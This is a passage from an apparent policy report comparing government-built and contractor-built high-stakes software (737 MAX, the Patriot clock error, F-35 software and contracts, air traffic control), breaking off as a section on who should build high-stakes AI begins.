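After the second crash, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. Their inspectors reached similar findings, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all of them again (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). FAA head Bryan Bedford said government inspectors could now look for defects earlier in production. The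 agency still caps MAX production, although it has raised the limit from 38 to 47 aircraft a month.

Correct airworthiness certificates would not have prevented either crash, because both aircraft had MCAS exactly as the FAA had approved it. The relevant power was the authority to find that a design meets the rules, which Boeing's delegates never entirely lost. Since the crashes, the FAA has made more of those findings itself. Whether that is enough depends on its engineers, who must now judge for themselves how quickly a surprised pilot will react.

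## Weapons software: Patriot, the F-35 and the Pentagon's own programmers

The FAA approves aircraft that other people buy, while the Pentagon sets the requirements for its weapons, pays for them, tests them and has its own people use them. It also employs some of the programmers who update their software. The Patriot missile system and the F-35 fighter both depend heavily on software that keeps changing, which weakens Hart and colleagues' case for leaving weapons to private firms.

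### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time:

1. When the radar detected a possible missile, the computer used its speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed signals only from a small window around that point, called the range gate.
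2. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1.
3. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. It runs 0.000110011001100… without end. The computer's registers held only 24 binary digits, so it cut off the rest and used a value of about 0.0999999046, which is too small by about 0.0000000954.
4. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second. Multiplied by that error, this gives a drift of 0.34 seconds.
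5. At about 2,000 metres a second, the speed behind GAO's figures, a Scud travels 687 metres in that time. The radar was looking in the wrong place.

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours. GAO elsewhere gives the Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles an hour. At that speed, the gate would have shifted about 575 metres after 100 hours, still far too much for the Patriot to track the missile.

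The prediction depends on the difference between two times, so an equal error in both would almost cancel out. The mathematician Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992 that programmers had added a more precise conversion to only some parts of the software, so the errors no longer matched.

The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe and to move often, running for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia, it defended fixed sites against missiles flying more than twice as fast as the aircraft it was built for. Testers working from the original requirements had little reason to run the system continuously for 100 hours.

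### Who found the fault and why the fix was late

Israeli crews detected the problem because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. The system had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had decided not to use portable ones for fear of causing a shutdown. On February 11 the Army's Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours.

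The project office wrote a correction and released it on February 16, five days later. It reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack, because wartime transport was slow to arrange.

A restart would have removed the error in 60 to 90 seconds by resetting the clock to zero. On February 21 the project office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. A simple calculation from the Israeli figure gives 20 hours. Army officials had not done that calculation because they assumed nobody ran a battery for that long.

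Raytheon, a private firm, built the Patriot, but the Army's project office was responsible for software changes during the war. GAO does not say whether the programmers were civil servants or contractors. The office released six modifications during the conflict, and a battery had to shut down for an hour or two to install each one. The office corrected code quickly but did a poor job of telling soldiers how to stay safe until the correction arrived.

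Congress got a public explanation within a year because a House subcommittee chairman asked GAO to investigate. The soldiers' families could not sue the government, because US courts bar claims for injuries that arise from military service. A working battery might not have saved the soldiers, since experts still dispute how often Patriots destroyed Scuds in that war.

### The F-35's unfinished upgrade

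Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 and develops most of its software. The Joint Program Office manages the programme for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for partner countries. The Pentagon expects the American fleet to cost more than $2 trillion over its 77-year life.

Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a $1.9 billion package of new computers, memory, cockpit displays and software for the F-35. It first had to run the aircraft's existing functions, and then support the new weapons and sensors of a larger upgrade called Block 4. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that TR-3 was about three years late. A supplier had delivered too few of the new processors, and a set of missile-warning sensors was unfinished. The software was also unstable, and test pilots found it did not start reliably.

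The programme had similar trouble ten years earlier, when Lockheed moved immature software onto new processors. Gilmore (2016), then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, told the Senate that the old version had averaged 32.5 hours between stability problems in flight tests, while an early version on the new processors averaged 4.3 hours. A later version was much more stable in the air, but crews had to restart systems or whole aircraft 27 times before takeoff across 30 flights.

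The US services at first refused to accept jets without working TR-3 equipment, so Lockheed parked them at its own sites while it kept building more. In July 2024 the programme office, worried about leaving more than 100 aircraft in storage, began accepting them with reduced software that lacked some combat functions already available on older F-35s. The services use these jets for training. The office withheld about $5 million per jet until Lockheed met certain conditions. By May 2025 it had accepted 174, so the withheld payments would come to roughly $870 million.

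The director's office, known as DOT&E, reported in March 2026 that the US services had still not received any combat-capable TR-3 jets. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* lists 158 TR-3 deliveries by the end of September 2025, fewer than GAO's earlier figure, perhaps because DOT&E counts only American aircraft. Lockheed expected to start delivering combat-capable TR-3 jets in 2026.

### What the testers found in the older software

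Most F-35s still use the previous computers, known as TR-2, and their software had problems too. The last planned version, 30R08, was mostly unusable for operational testing during the year to September 2025.

| TR-2 software version | Test versions planned | Test versions needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned functions included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
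| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not released by September 2025 | No |

In February 2024 the operational testers halted tests of 30R08 because of severe faults and poor stability. They resumed limited testing that October. During the following year they filed 17 deficiency reports on the software, six of them in the most serious category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate regression testing. The testers did find the latest version more stable.

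The total number of open deficiencies has been much higher. Gilmore counted 1,165 in March 2016, including 151 that could cause death, severe injury, or major damage to the aircraft or its readiness for combat. Some of these concerned hardware.

Pilots sometimes have to reset the F-35's mission systems in flight, which could be dangerous in combat. Official reliability figures understate the problem because the logistics system does not log these resets automatically and pilots often do not report them.

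Testing delays are better documented than accidents caused by the software. In January 2025 an F-35A crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska after ice in its landing gear caused its sensors to indicate that it was on the ground. As in the MAX crashes, the flight-control software acted on false readings. It switched to its settings for ground operation, and the pilot lost control but ejected safely.

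### Fees for late aircraft

Lockheed delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. Under the contract, Lockheed could earn part of its incentive fee for on-time delivery even if an aircraft was up to 60 days late. GAO found that the programme had paid Lockheed hundreds of millions of dollars in performance fees while the delays grew.

Officials then realised that, because of TR-3, Lockheed would earn almost none of the punctuality fee on the next group of aircraft. They changed the contract to give Lockheed the money in other ways, with more than $100 million for better software laboratories and more than $100 million for repairs, TR-3 hardware and test equipment. The office argued that these payments addressed the causes of the delays. That may be true of the laboratories, but the office was still paying Lockheed extra to solve problems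 that had made it late.

Defense One (2025) quotes Lockheed's reply that it is "dedicated to meeting our customer requirements" and is investing in its business and digital systems.

Maintenance contracts have similar weaknesses. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 percent in 2021 to 25 percent in 2025. Spare parts and corrosion were among the causes, but Air Force officials also blamed the arrival of new jets that could not fight because their software was late.

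Between 2020 and 2023 Lockheed earned over $114 million in fees tied to readiness and the supply of parts. The contract let the two sides adjust the measured results for problems outside Lockheed's control, such as delays by the military services. GAO thought the adjustments followed the contract, but estimated that the fees would have been about $60 million without them.

Programme officials said that Lockheed had "a lot of leverage" in negotiations and that it considered the services' targets unrealistic. The officials also argued that a firm should not lose money for failures it could not prevent. That is reasonable, but the contract's targets were well below what the services needed, so Lockheed could earn a bonus while the fleet fell short of those needs.

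### The logistics system

Lockheed also developed the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which manages the F-35's maintenance and spare parts. When a squadron moved, ALIS was supposed to transfer the squadron's aircraft records automatically, but in 2016 staff often had to correct the files by hand. Gilmore warned that ALIS could let mechanics install parts that were no longer suitable after an aircraft had been modified, which he called a potential safety issue. The programme was reluctant to let testers probe the working system for cybersecurity flaws, for fear of disrupting it.

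The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with a system called ODIN. In 2026 DOT&E was still asking the programme to correct security flaws in ALIS before moving its software to ODIN, and to make ODIN record the resets pilots perform in flight.

### One simulator from Lockheed, another from the Navy

The F-35's testers needed a simulator because no test range could reproduce all the modern air defences that the aircraft might face. The contractor was supposed to provide one, called the Verification Simulation, but had not delivered a usable system after eight years of planning and $250 million in extra funding added since 2010. In *F-35 JSF*, their chapter on the aircraft for the 2015 fiscal year, the Pentagon's testers blamed poor leadership by both the contractor and the programme office.

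In August 2015 the programme office abruptly switched to a government-led replacement proposed by the Naval Air Systems Command, the Navy's aircraft development organisation. The testers correctly predicted that this Joint Simulation Environment would not be ready in time. Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing* reports that the 64 simulated missions were due to finish in September 2020. Pilots completed them on September 21, 2023, three years late.

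Both sides contributed to the delay. According to Aviation Week's *F-35 JSE Delay Due To Dispute With Lockheed, DOD Says*, the government team started slowly because it disagreed with Lockheed about how to proceed. The simulator also depended on "F-35 in a box", Lockheed's software model of the aircraft's sensors. Lockheed told Breaking Defense (2023) that the government led the simulator project and that its role had been to help the Navy integrate digital models of the aircraft.

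DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that the government's simulator still had 65 shortfalls against its requirements when testing began. But Air Force testers approved it for the trials, and it supplied the final 42 percent of the required test missions, according to DOT&E. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, long after it had begun buying the aircraft in large numbers.

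The Navy succeeded where Lockheed had failed, but the comparison is less favourable to government than it looks, because the same programme office supervised both attempts and the Navy's version could not work without Lockheed's software. The clearest advantage of the government's version is that the Pentagon can adapt it for other uses. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, describes the simulator as government-owned and non-proprietary. The services are extending it to other aircraft, including the F-22 and F/A-18, and setting up new sites for training.

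Each major version of the F-35's software needs a matching version of Lockheed's model. DOT&E complained in 2026 that the programme had contracts for too few matching versions, so testers could still run out of up-to-date ones.

### Who may change the code

Data rights determine who may use, alter or share technical information such as software and engineering drawings. Under US defence contracts, they depend largely on who paid for the work. The government usually has broad rights to software it funded, but a firm that developed software entirely at its own expense can restrict what the government does with it.

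Lockheed wanted licence fees for some algorithms in "F-35 in a box", and the programme office disputed Lockheed's claim to have paid for them alone. They settled in April 2024, according to Overt Defense's *F-35 Joint Program Office and Lockheed Martin Resolve Joint Simulation Environment Data* (2024). The agreement let the services run simulators at their own sites and let Air Force and Navy programmers help maintain the F-35's onboard software. Lieutenant General Mike Schmidt, who ran the programme, said the agreement had "significant implications for organic software development", meaning development by the government itself (F-35 Joint Program Office (2024)).

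The settlement did not solve the wider problem. In 2014 GAO advised the Pentagon to work out which F-35 technical data it owned, what else it needed and what that would cost. The Pentagon agreed, but had not finished by 2026. Maintainers lack the data to repair some serious corrosion without contractors. Other projects to let military staff do more maintenance never started because buying the data cost too much or negotiations took too long.

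These rights are cheaper to obtain while firms are still competing for the original contract. Once one firm has won it, as Oracle did at the Department of Veterans Affairs, the customer has much less bargaining power. But firms have less reason to invest their own money in software they must hand over.

### The Pentagon's own programmers

The military services employ large numbers of software engineers. An Air Force group of mostly civilian employees at Hill Air Force Base in Utah maintains software for the F-16 and other weapons. Navy engineers at China Lake, California, have led software upgrades for the F/A-18, working with Boeing, which builds the aircraft. Both groups mix in-house and contracted work, as NASA does with its Moon rocket.

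Federal law protects some of this work. One provision requires the Pentagon to keep government-owned and government-operated facilities that can maintain essential weapons. Another bars each service from spending more than 50 percent of its annual depot maintenance money on contractors. Depot maintenance means major repairs and overhauls, and the law also counts much software maintenance. The limit keeps people and workshops in government, but it does not guarantee that government engineers have the source code for a particular aircraft or know it well enough to change it.

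A government laboratory also writes part of what the F-35 needs to fight. The US Reprogramming Laboratory produces mission data files, which help the aircraft's sensors tell a hostile radar from a friendly one. Its work suffered from poor support in 2015 and 2016:

- The programme office had a $45 million budget for new equipment from 2013 but did not order the equipment in time.
- The laboratory for partner countries was due to be better equipped than the American one.
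- The Marine Corps wanted to declare its F-35s ready in July 2015, so the programme and the Marines told the laboratory to cut short its tests.

Gilmore said nobody understood the risks of flying with the resulting files. The government programmers faced the same deadline pressure as a contractor's would have, and their own customer had failed to buy the tools they needed.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reported on defence software in 2018. According to a task force member's workshop summary, recorded in the National Academies' *Software Sustainment and Maintenance of Weapons Systems* (2020), the task force examined how the design and management of software affect whether the Pentagon can buy and maintain it well. It also called for more software expertise among the people who buy weapons.

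In 2019 a second advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, visited programmes and estimated that software was reaching users 2 to 10 times more slowly than it could (*DIB SWAP Program Visits Questions and Observations*, 2019). It blamed outdated requirements, testing rules and a lack of trust in software. The board's *DIB SWAP Study* (2019) adds that the Pentagon's personnel rules and culture kept its military and civilian software skills from growing fast or deep enough. Its *Software is Never Done* (2019) concluded that the existing approach took too long, cost too much and exposed troops to unacceptable risk.

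The National Academies' study of the Air Force's software maintainers, *Air Force Software Sustainment and Maintenance of Weapons Systems* (2020), warned that they would face increasing difficulty as weapons depended more on software. It urged the Pentagon to apply modern commercial practices throughout a weapon's life, including during maintenance. None of this establishes whether Hill or China Lake produces better software than a contractor. The F-35's contractor-built software has had far more public scrutiny than theirs.

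The Innovation Board and the F-35's testers disagree in part about what causes delays. The board considered some testing requirements an obstacle. But the F-35's testers spent much of their time waiting for software stable enough to test, so weaker requirements would mostly have put unstable software into service sooner. The board's criticism applies better to small, frequent updates than to a fighter whose new software versions break old functions.

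### The independent test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because it did not trust the military services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The services' test units carry out the operational tests. DOT&E approves the test plans for major weapons, observes the tests, and reports its findings to the defence secretary and Congress. A programme cannot legally enter full-rate production until realistic testing is complete and Congress has received DOT&E's report.

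DOT&E's warnings about the F-35 were accurate. In 2016 the programme planned to begin its main operational tests by August 2017. Gilmore called the schedule unrealistic and said development flights would not finish before January 2018. The operational tests ended in September 2023, after a delay even longer than Gilmore had warned.

However, the law lets a programme buy hundreds of aircraft at what the programme calls a low rate of production before DOT&E reports. That happened with the F-35, and the Pentagon then had to pay to modify jets it already owned. DOT&E can document a problem and embarrass the people responsible, but it cannot make a contractor fix the software.

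In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said the cuts would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. The services still test weapons themselves, but their testers work for the organisations that want the weapons, and DOT&E now has fewer people to check their test plans.

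Separate staff losses have already reduced cybersecurity testing of the F-35. Its operational testers planned nine tests for fiscal year 2025 and carried out three, mainly because their cybersecurity team had lost many of its people.

### Buying software faster

The Pentagon is also changing how it buys software. In March 2025 Hegseth made the "software acquisition pathway" the preferred route for developing it. The Pentagon had created this route in 2020, after the Innovation Board's report, to deliver working software in frequent releases instead of one large product after years of development. In November 2025 Hegseth announced a broader overhaul that favours commercial products and puts related weapons under one senior official with more power to move money between them.

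The F-35 will be one of the tests. Congress told the Pentagon to manage Block 4 and TR-3 as a separate part of the programme with its own cost and schedule targets, and officials plan to combine the software pathway with the ordinary process for buying major weapons. They have also removed or postponed some planned functions, and expect to finish the smaller package in 2031 at the earliest, five years after the original date for the full one. Splitting the work into smaller releases makes sense, but the F-35's software teams were already supposed to be doing this, and DOT&E found that they had not become any better at meeting their schedules.

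More frequent releases also require a customer that can judge each one quickly. F-35 officials told GAO that cuts to the programme office's workforce were among the risks to their plans for maintaining the aircraft.

DOT&E has adapted to the new approach. Its acting director, Carroll Quade, says in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office will rely more on data from a weapon's whole life, including the contractor's own tests. Testers could then find faults earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. But DOT&E's judgment could also rest more on evidence that the builder chose to collect, as the FAA's did with the MAX. The effect will depend largely on whether the remaining staff can inspect the raw results and demand further tests.

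Quade also wants manufacturers to build diagnostic tools into weapons software. Israeli crews found the Patriot's clock error because they had data recorders. The Pentagon has no equivalent record of in-flight resets, so it still cannot say how often F-35 pilots have to restart their systems.

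## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases cover ten systems, because three of them contain two each. In the table, controlling the code means deciding on changes to it, which is easier to establish than legal ownership.

| System | Who employed the programmers | Who controlled the code | Who checked it | Who paid for defects | Harm | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
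| Space Shuttle | IBM and its successors; Rockwell for the backup | NASA | The firm's own verifiers, NASA's laboratories, a second firm from 1988 | NASA | No losses caused by software | NASA, to Congress |
| Moon rocket and launch control | NASA and support contractors | NASA | NASA's laboratories and independent verification staff | NASA | None; large overruns at Kennedy | NASA, to its inspector general |
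| Starliner | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing, with limited NASA insight | Mostly Boeing | No injuries; one failed mission | Boeing and NASA |
| Crew Dragon | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX, with closer NASA scrutiny | SpaceX | No injuries | Not yet tested |
| Therac-25 | AECL | AECL | AECL | Patients; AECL settled at least two lawsuits | Six overdoses, at least two of them fatal | AECL, in court; no official inquiry |
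| VistA | Veterans Affairs (VA) | VA | VA staff | VA | Nine patients given wrong or prolonged doses in 2008 | VA |
| Oracle's records system | Cerner, then Oracle | Oracle | Oracle; VA's inspectors after launch | Mostly VA | 149 cases of harm among 1,286 lost orders reviewed | VA and Oracle, to Congress |
| 737 MAX | Collins Aerospace, to Boeing's requirements | Boeing | Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Boeing, over $18 billion by its own estimate | 346 deaths | Boeing, in a criminal settlement |
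| Patriot | Raytheon at first; unclear for wartime changes | The Army | Testers using the original requirements | The Army | 28 soldiers killed by a missile it did not engage | The Army, to Congress |
| F-35 | Mostly Lockheed Martin | Lockheed and the Pentagon, in dispute | Lockheed, military testers, DOT&E | Mostly the Pentagon | No deaths traced to software; years of delay | The programme office and Lockheed |

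Many of the faults came from requirements (MCAS), the boundary between two systems (Starliner's jet maps) or outdated assumptions about use (the Patriot's clock), and few were slips by a programmer.

AECL, the Army's Patriot office, Boeing and Cerner each had a warning before the worst harm occurred, but failed to act on it or pass it on clearly in time.

### Four explanations and three matched pairs

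Three pairs of systems did the same job for the same customer, so they allow a fairer comparison than the full table.

| Pair | What was the same | What differed | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starliner and Crew Dragon | Customer, type of contract, private builder | NASA's scrutiny, the firms' methods, SpaceX's cargo flights | Crew Dragon, clearly |
| VistA and Oracle's system | Customer and type of patient | Builder's employer, age of the software, central or local control | VistA on lost orders; Oracle's sharing of records across sites was the reason for buying it |
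| Lockheed's and the Navy's F-35 simulators | Programme office, purpose, Lockheed's model of the aircraft | Who led the work | The Navy's, three years late |

**The builder's employer**, whether government or private, explains little of the difference in safety records. Private firms wrote both MCAS and the Shuttle's software, which has the best-documented record in the table. AECL was government-owned but behaved like any other vendor. Private firms also built both Starliner and Crew Dragon, so the type of employer cannot explain the gap between them.

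The other two pairs seem to favour government, but neither isolates the effect of who employed the developers. VistA had decades to mature, and the Navy needed Lockheed's software to finish its simulator. The Shuttle and VistA teams both had the advantage of working beside the people who knew what the software had to do, and a government can ask for this from a contractor as well as from its own staff.

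The type of contract explains who paid for overruns better than it explains which systems were safe. Boeing absorbed about $2 billion of Starliner's overruns under a fixed-price contract, while NASA paid for Kennedy's. Hart and colleagues' theory of incomplete contracts fits Starliner but not Crew Dragon, which had the same type of contract. The MAX had no government contract, but one of the strongest financial pressures in any of the cases came from a commercial contract, in which Boeing promised Southwest a discount if pilots needed simulator training.

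**The independence of the checkers** fits the outcomes in more of the cases. A second firm found dangerous errors in the Shuttle's software that IBM had missed, nobody outside AECL checked the Therac-25 before it went on sale, and Boeing managed the people who checked the MAX for the FAA. Two departments, the Pentagon and VA, bought the same Oracle records system. The Pentagon's independent testers found problems early, and it finished its rollout while VA's was stalled. VA had dropped its plan for a similar assessment.

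Independent review was not enough on its own, though. An independent firm checked the Milstar rocket's software and missed a misplaced decimal point. DOT&E reported the F-35's faults accurately for years while the Pentagon bought hundreds of the aircraft. VA's inspectors uncovered the unknown queue only after it had harmed patients.

**In-house technical competence** fits the cases best, though not perfectly. NASA staff spent more time on SpaceX than on Boeing, and SpaceX did better. The FAA had 45 people supervising about 1,500 at Boeing. VA took control of its records purchase away from the hospital service, which had the experience. On the Shuttle, NASA ran the software in its own laboratories, but it had lost much of its ability to question the contractors' work on the rest of the vehicle.

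Two cases do not fit the pattern well. Kennedy Space Center had plenty of engineers but still managed its launch software poorly. Canada's radiation regulator understood the Therac-25's weaknesses in 1985 but could not get AECL to add an independent check of the turntable in time. Competence seems to help when the people who have it can also stop a release, as NASA did in 1984 when it delayed a Shuttle launch because of a timing test.

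Explaining an accident by the customer's lack of competence can also be circular, because investigators can nearly always find a question afterwards that a more competent customer would have asked. Staffing figures and NASA's decision to assess SpaceX more fully than Boeing are better evidence because they describe the situation before anyone knew the outcome.

### Audits, lawsuits and the gap between them

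Agencies answer mainly to auditors and legislators, who can publish extensive findings but impose few consequences. NASA's inspector general documented Kennedy Space Center's cost overrun, and taxpayers covered it. VA has gone years without completing some of GAO's recommendations on its records system.

Firms can lose much more money than government developers. Boeing paid for most of Starliner's overruns and agreed to pay $2.5 billion over the MAX. But these penalties depend on someone being willing to impose them. The F-35 programme withheld payments from Lockheed but also gave it new ways to earn fees it was about to miss. Courts were also an uncertain remedy, since US law barred the Dhahran families from suing and a jury acquitted the only person charged over the MAX.

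When an agency and a firm share responsibility for a system, each can blame the other. After rendezvous software failed on Endeavour in 1992, the organisations involved blamed one another, and VA and Cerner disagreed about who had approved the unknown queue.

The same thing happened on November 13, 2026, when the FAA halted departures across the United States for more than four hours. Data had flooded the network that connects its control centres, at a rate of roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and 17 of the 22 centres that handle aircraft between airports became unstable. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, sets out the competing accounts:

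- L3Harris, the firm that runs the network for the FAA, blamed an incompatibility between two kinds of router, made worse by moving a circuit from copper wire to fibre. It has asked the manufacturer for a software change.
- The manufacturer, Juniper, said its router had "functioned as it was configured by the installer".
- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first suggested contractor error or faulty equipment, then criticised L3Harris for taking too long to find the problem.
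- FAA head Bryan Bedford said he took full responsibility.

Bedford later told a House hearing that a contractor had accidentally set off the shutdown while trying to solve a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). These accounts could all be true, because a router can follow its settings exactly and still conflict with another model, and the customer can fail to notice until traffic floods the network.

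ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy's department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris and said the FAA should have better oversight. AP's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) reports that Duffy told Congress the department had to watch its contractors more closely. The inspector general's office had already traced a 2009 outage to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, which later merged into L3Harris.

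The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that incentives matter more than who employs the technicians. In *Privatize Air Traffic Control, Redux* (2026), he points out that airlines bear the cost when the air traffic control system fails but have almost no say in how the FAA runs it. System failures also harmed patients at Spokane and passengers on the MAX, who had even less say than the airlines do.

### Why published faults are a poor measure

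Agencies have auditors who publish their findings. Two months before the ground stop, GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) reported that the FAA had neither a reliable cost estimate nor an integrated schedule for its new air traffic system. Firms seldom publish their defect logs, so outsiders usually learn about defects from a customer's audit, a lawsuit or an accident. Orr could list the Shuttle's severe errors, but the public cannot do the same for Crew Dragon. Counting known faults therefore makes government systems look worse than commercial ones, and openly managed contracts look worse than closed ones.

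Control towers show how large this bias can be. The FAA staffs some airport towers itself and pays contractors to staff others. DOT Office of Inspector General's *Contract Towers Continue To Provide Cost-Effective and Safe Air Traffic Services* (2012) compared the two groups using figures for fiscal year 2010:

| | 240 contract towers | 92 similar FAA towers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported safety incidents | 197 | 362 |
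| Incidents per million aircraft operations | 13.6 | 31.6 |

Contractors reported fewer than half as many incidents as the FAA for the same traffic, but underreporting may explain part of the gap. Controllers have to report their own mistakes, and contract controllers, unlike FAA controllers, had no protected system for reporting them voluntarily. When the FAA visited 17 contract towers, about 30 percent of the controllers it interviewed did not know the current definition of a runway incursion, the most common type of incident. After the FAA stressed the need to report them, reports from contract towers rose sharply.

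FAA inspections avoid part of this problem because the inspectors find the faults themselves. They recorded 156 deficiencies at 30 contract towers and 338 at 30 comparable FAA towers. But the FAA towers averaged 16 staff and the contract towers six, so the contract towers had slightly more deficiencies per employee, about 0.86 against 0.69. Staffing matters here because some of the deficiencies were incomplete training records. An earlier audit, in 2003, found no notable difference in safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Traffic Inc*. The tower data suggest that contractors did the job for much less money without any clear loss of safety.

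### Moving air traffic control out of government

Many countries have commercialised air traffic control, moving it from a government department to a separate body that charges for its services and may still belong to the state. Commercialisation offers more data than the seven cases, but it changes who runs the service as well as who writes the software.

GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2005) examined air traffic control providers in Australia, Canada, Germany, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and reported that safety had stayed the same or improved. In Germany, cases of aircraft coming dangerously close fell from 23 in 1995 to 8 in 2003. In Canada, incidents in which aircraft came closer than the rules allow fell from 0.96 to 0.79 per 100,000 movements between 1999/2000 and 2003/2004. In the United Kingdom, the number of incidents in the riskiest category fell from 9 in 2001 to 1 in 2004.

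None of these figures compares a government department with its successor. Germany commercialised in 1993 and Canada in 1996, so both series start after the change, and GAO said such comparisons were generally not feasible because the old departments had kept too little data. The British numbers are very small, and air traffic declined after the September 11 attacks. GAO's study can show that safety did not collapse after commercialisation, but not that commercialisation made flying safer, since incidents might have fallen anyway.

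A larger study of ten commercialised providers from 1997 to 2004 tried to add a government department, the FAA, for comparison. McDougall, who led the study, presented the results in *ATC Commercialization Policy* (2006). Serious incidents per flight fell at every provider except Switzerland's. The researchers had no safety trend data for the FAA, so they compared it with the providers only on costs and modernisation. *Commercialization of air traffic control greatly improves performance* (2008), a summary of the published study, nevertheless lists safety among the areas that commercialisation had greatly improved. Seven of the ten providers had helped to pay for the research, and McDougall had managed the design of Canada's provider while he worked for the government.

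McDougall's more useful finding was that a provider's ownership was not a critical factor. The study also concluded that governments should strengthen their safety regulators before they commercialise, and GAO's evidence supports this. Many of Canada's safety staff moved to the new company, and for the first six months the regulator had too few people to inspect it on time. German and British officials also worried that they could not match the salaries their providers paid. A government that transfers a service can lose competence along with it, as happened when Shuttle work was contracted out.

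Later evidence has not settled the matter. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2017 that there was no "conclusive evidence" that any model was better or worse than the others, including on safety, according to OPB's *Privatizing air traffic control* (2025). Reason Foundation's *Aviation Policy News*, which favours taking air traffic control out of the FAA, cites a fall in Canada's accident rate from 3.7 to 2.8 per 100,000 aircraft movements between 2013 and 2023. But most causes of accidents are outside an air traffic provider's control, and Canada had commercialised its air traffic service 17 years before that period began.

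### In-house and contracted software teams

Direct evidence on software is thinner. Bagchi, Kirs and Udo's *A Comparative Analysis of Offshored and Onshored Software Development Projects* matched 57 pairs of projects from 17 countries between 1991 and 2003, and found that offshored projects took longer than similar onshore ones. A related paired study, *Characteristics and determinants of insourced and offshored projects*, found that in-house projects finished significantly sooner. Matching removes some of the differences in size and difficulty, but both studies measured time, and a team can finish early either because it is good or because it tested less.

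*Outsourcing in Global Software Development* (2026) asked about quality in a survey of 80 customers who had hired outside developers. It compared contractors in nearby time zones with contractors far away and included no in-house teams. Customers also cannot report errors they have not found. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* examined Windows Vista, but only to test whether the location of a company's teams matters.

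A better test would have in-house and contracted teams work on similar software, with the same people looking equally hard for faults in each team's work after release and counting them per thousand changed lines. The Shuttle's record gives a rough figure of 0.14 for one contractor. Ranking the builders of VistA, Crew Dragon and the Moon rocket would require figures collected in the same way.

### The limits of the evidence

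These cases are famous, most of them because something went wrong. Software that worked without incident for 20 years, whether built by contractors or government programmers, led to no commission reports. The table can therefore show that a given arrangement can fail, but not how often it does.

The systems also differ greatly in difficulty. The Moon rocket's flight software has about 50,000 lines of code and does its main job in eight minutes. Starliner's has about a million, and the F-35's must keep working while Lockheed adds new weapons and sensors. NASA's in-house success may be partly due to its smaller task.

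The seven cases are also not fully independent. NASA was the customer in three of them, and Boeing built both Starliner and the MAX. Nancy Leveson led or co-wrote main accounts of the Shuttle's checkers, the Therac-25 and VA's records. She has long argued that accidents come from organisations and system design more than from individual bugs. The evidence in those three cases supports her view, but a researcher with another theory might have asked different questions and collected different facts.

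Accidents are also too rare to measure most of these risks directly. The Shuttle flew 135 times without a loss caused by software, but a vehicle with a 1 in 46 chance of such a loss per flight would have about a 5 percent chance of matching that record. For Crew Dragon, which had flown 20 crewed missions by June 2026, including private ones, the equivalent risk is 14 percent per flight. Confirming NASA's late estimate for the Shuttle, 1 in 4,400, with the same confidence would take about 13,200 flights without a software loss.

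## Who should build high-stakes AI

As of late 2026, private companies build the strongest AI models, and governments are among their customers. NASA commissioned and paid for the Shuttle's software, but no agency commissioned Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. The debate over who should build high-stakes AI is therefore mostly about whether governments should take over, copy or direct work that firms already do. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

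### What governments build and run

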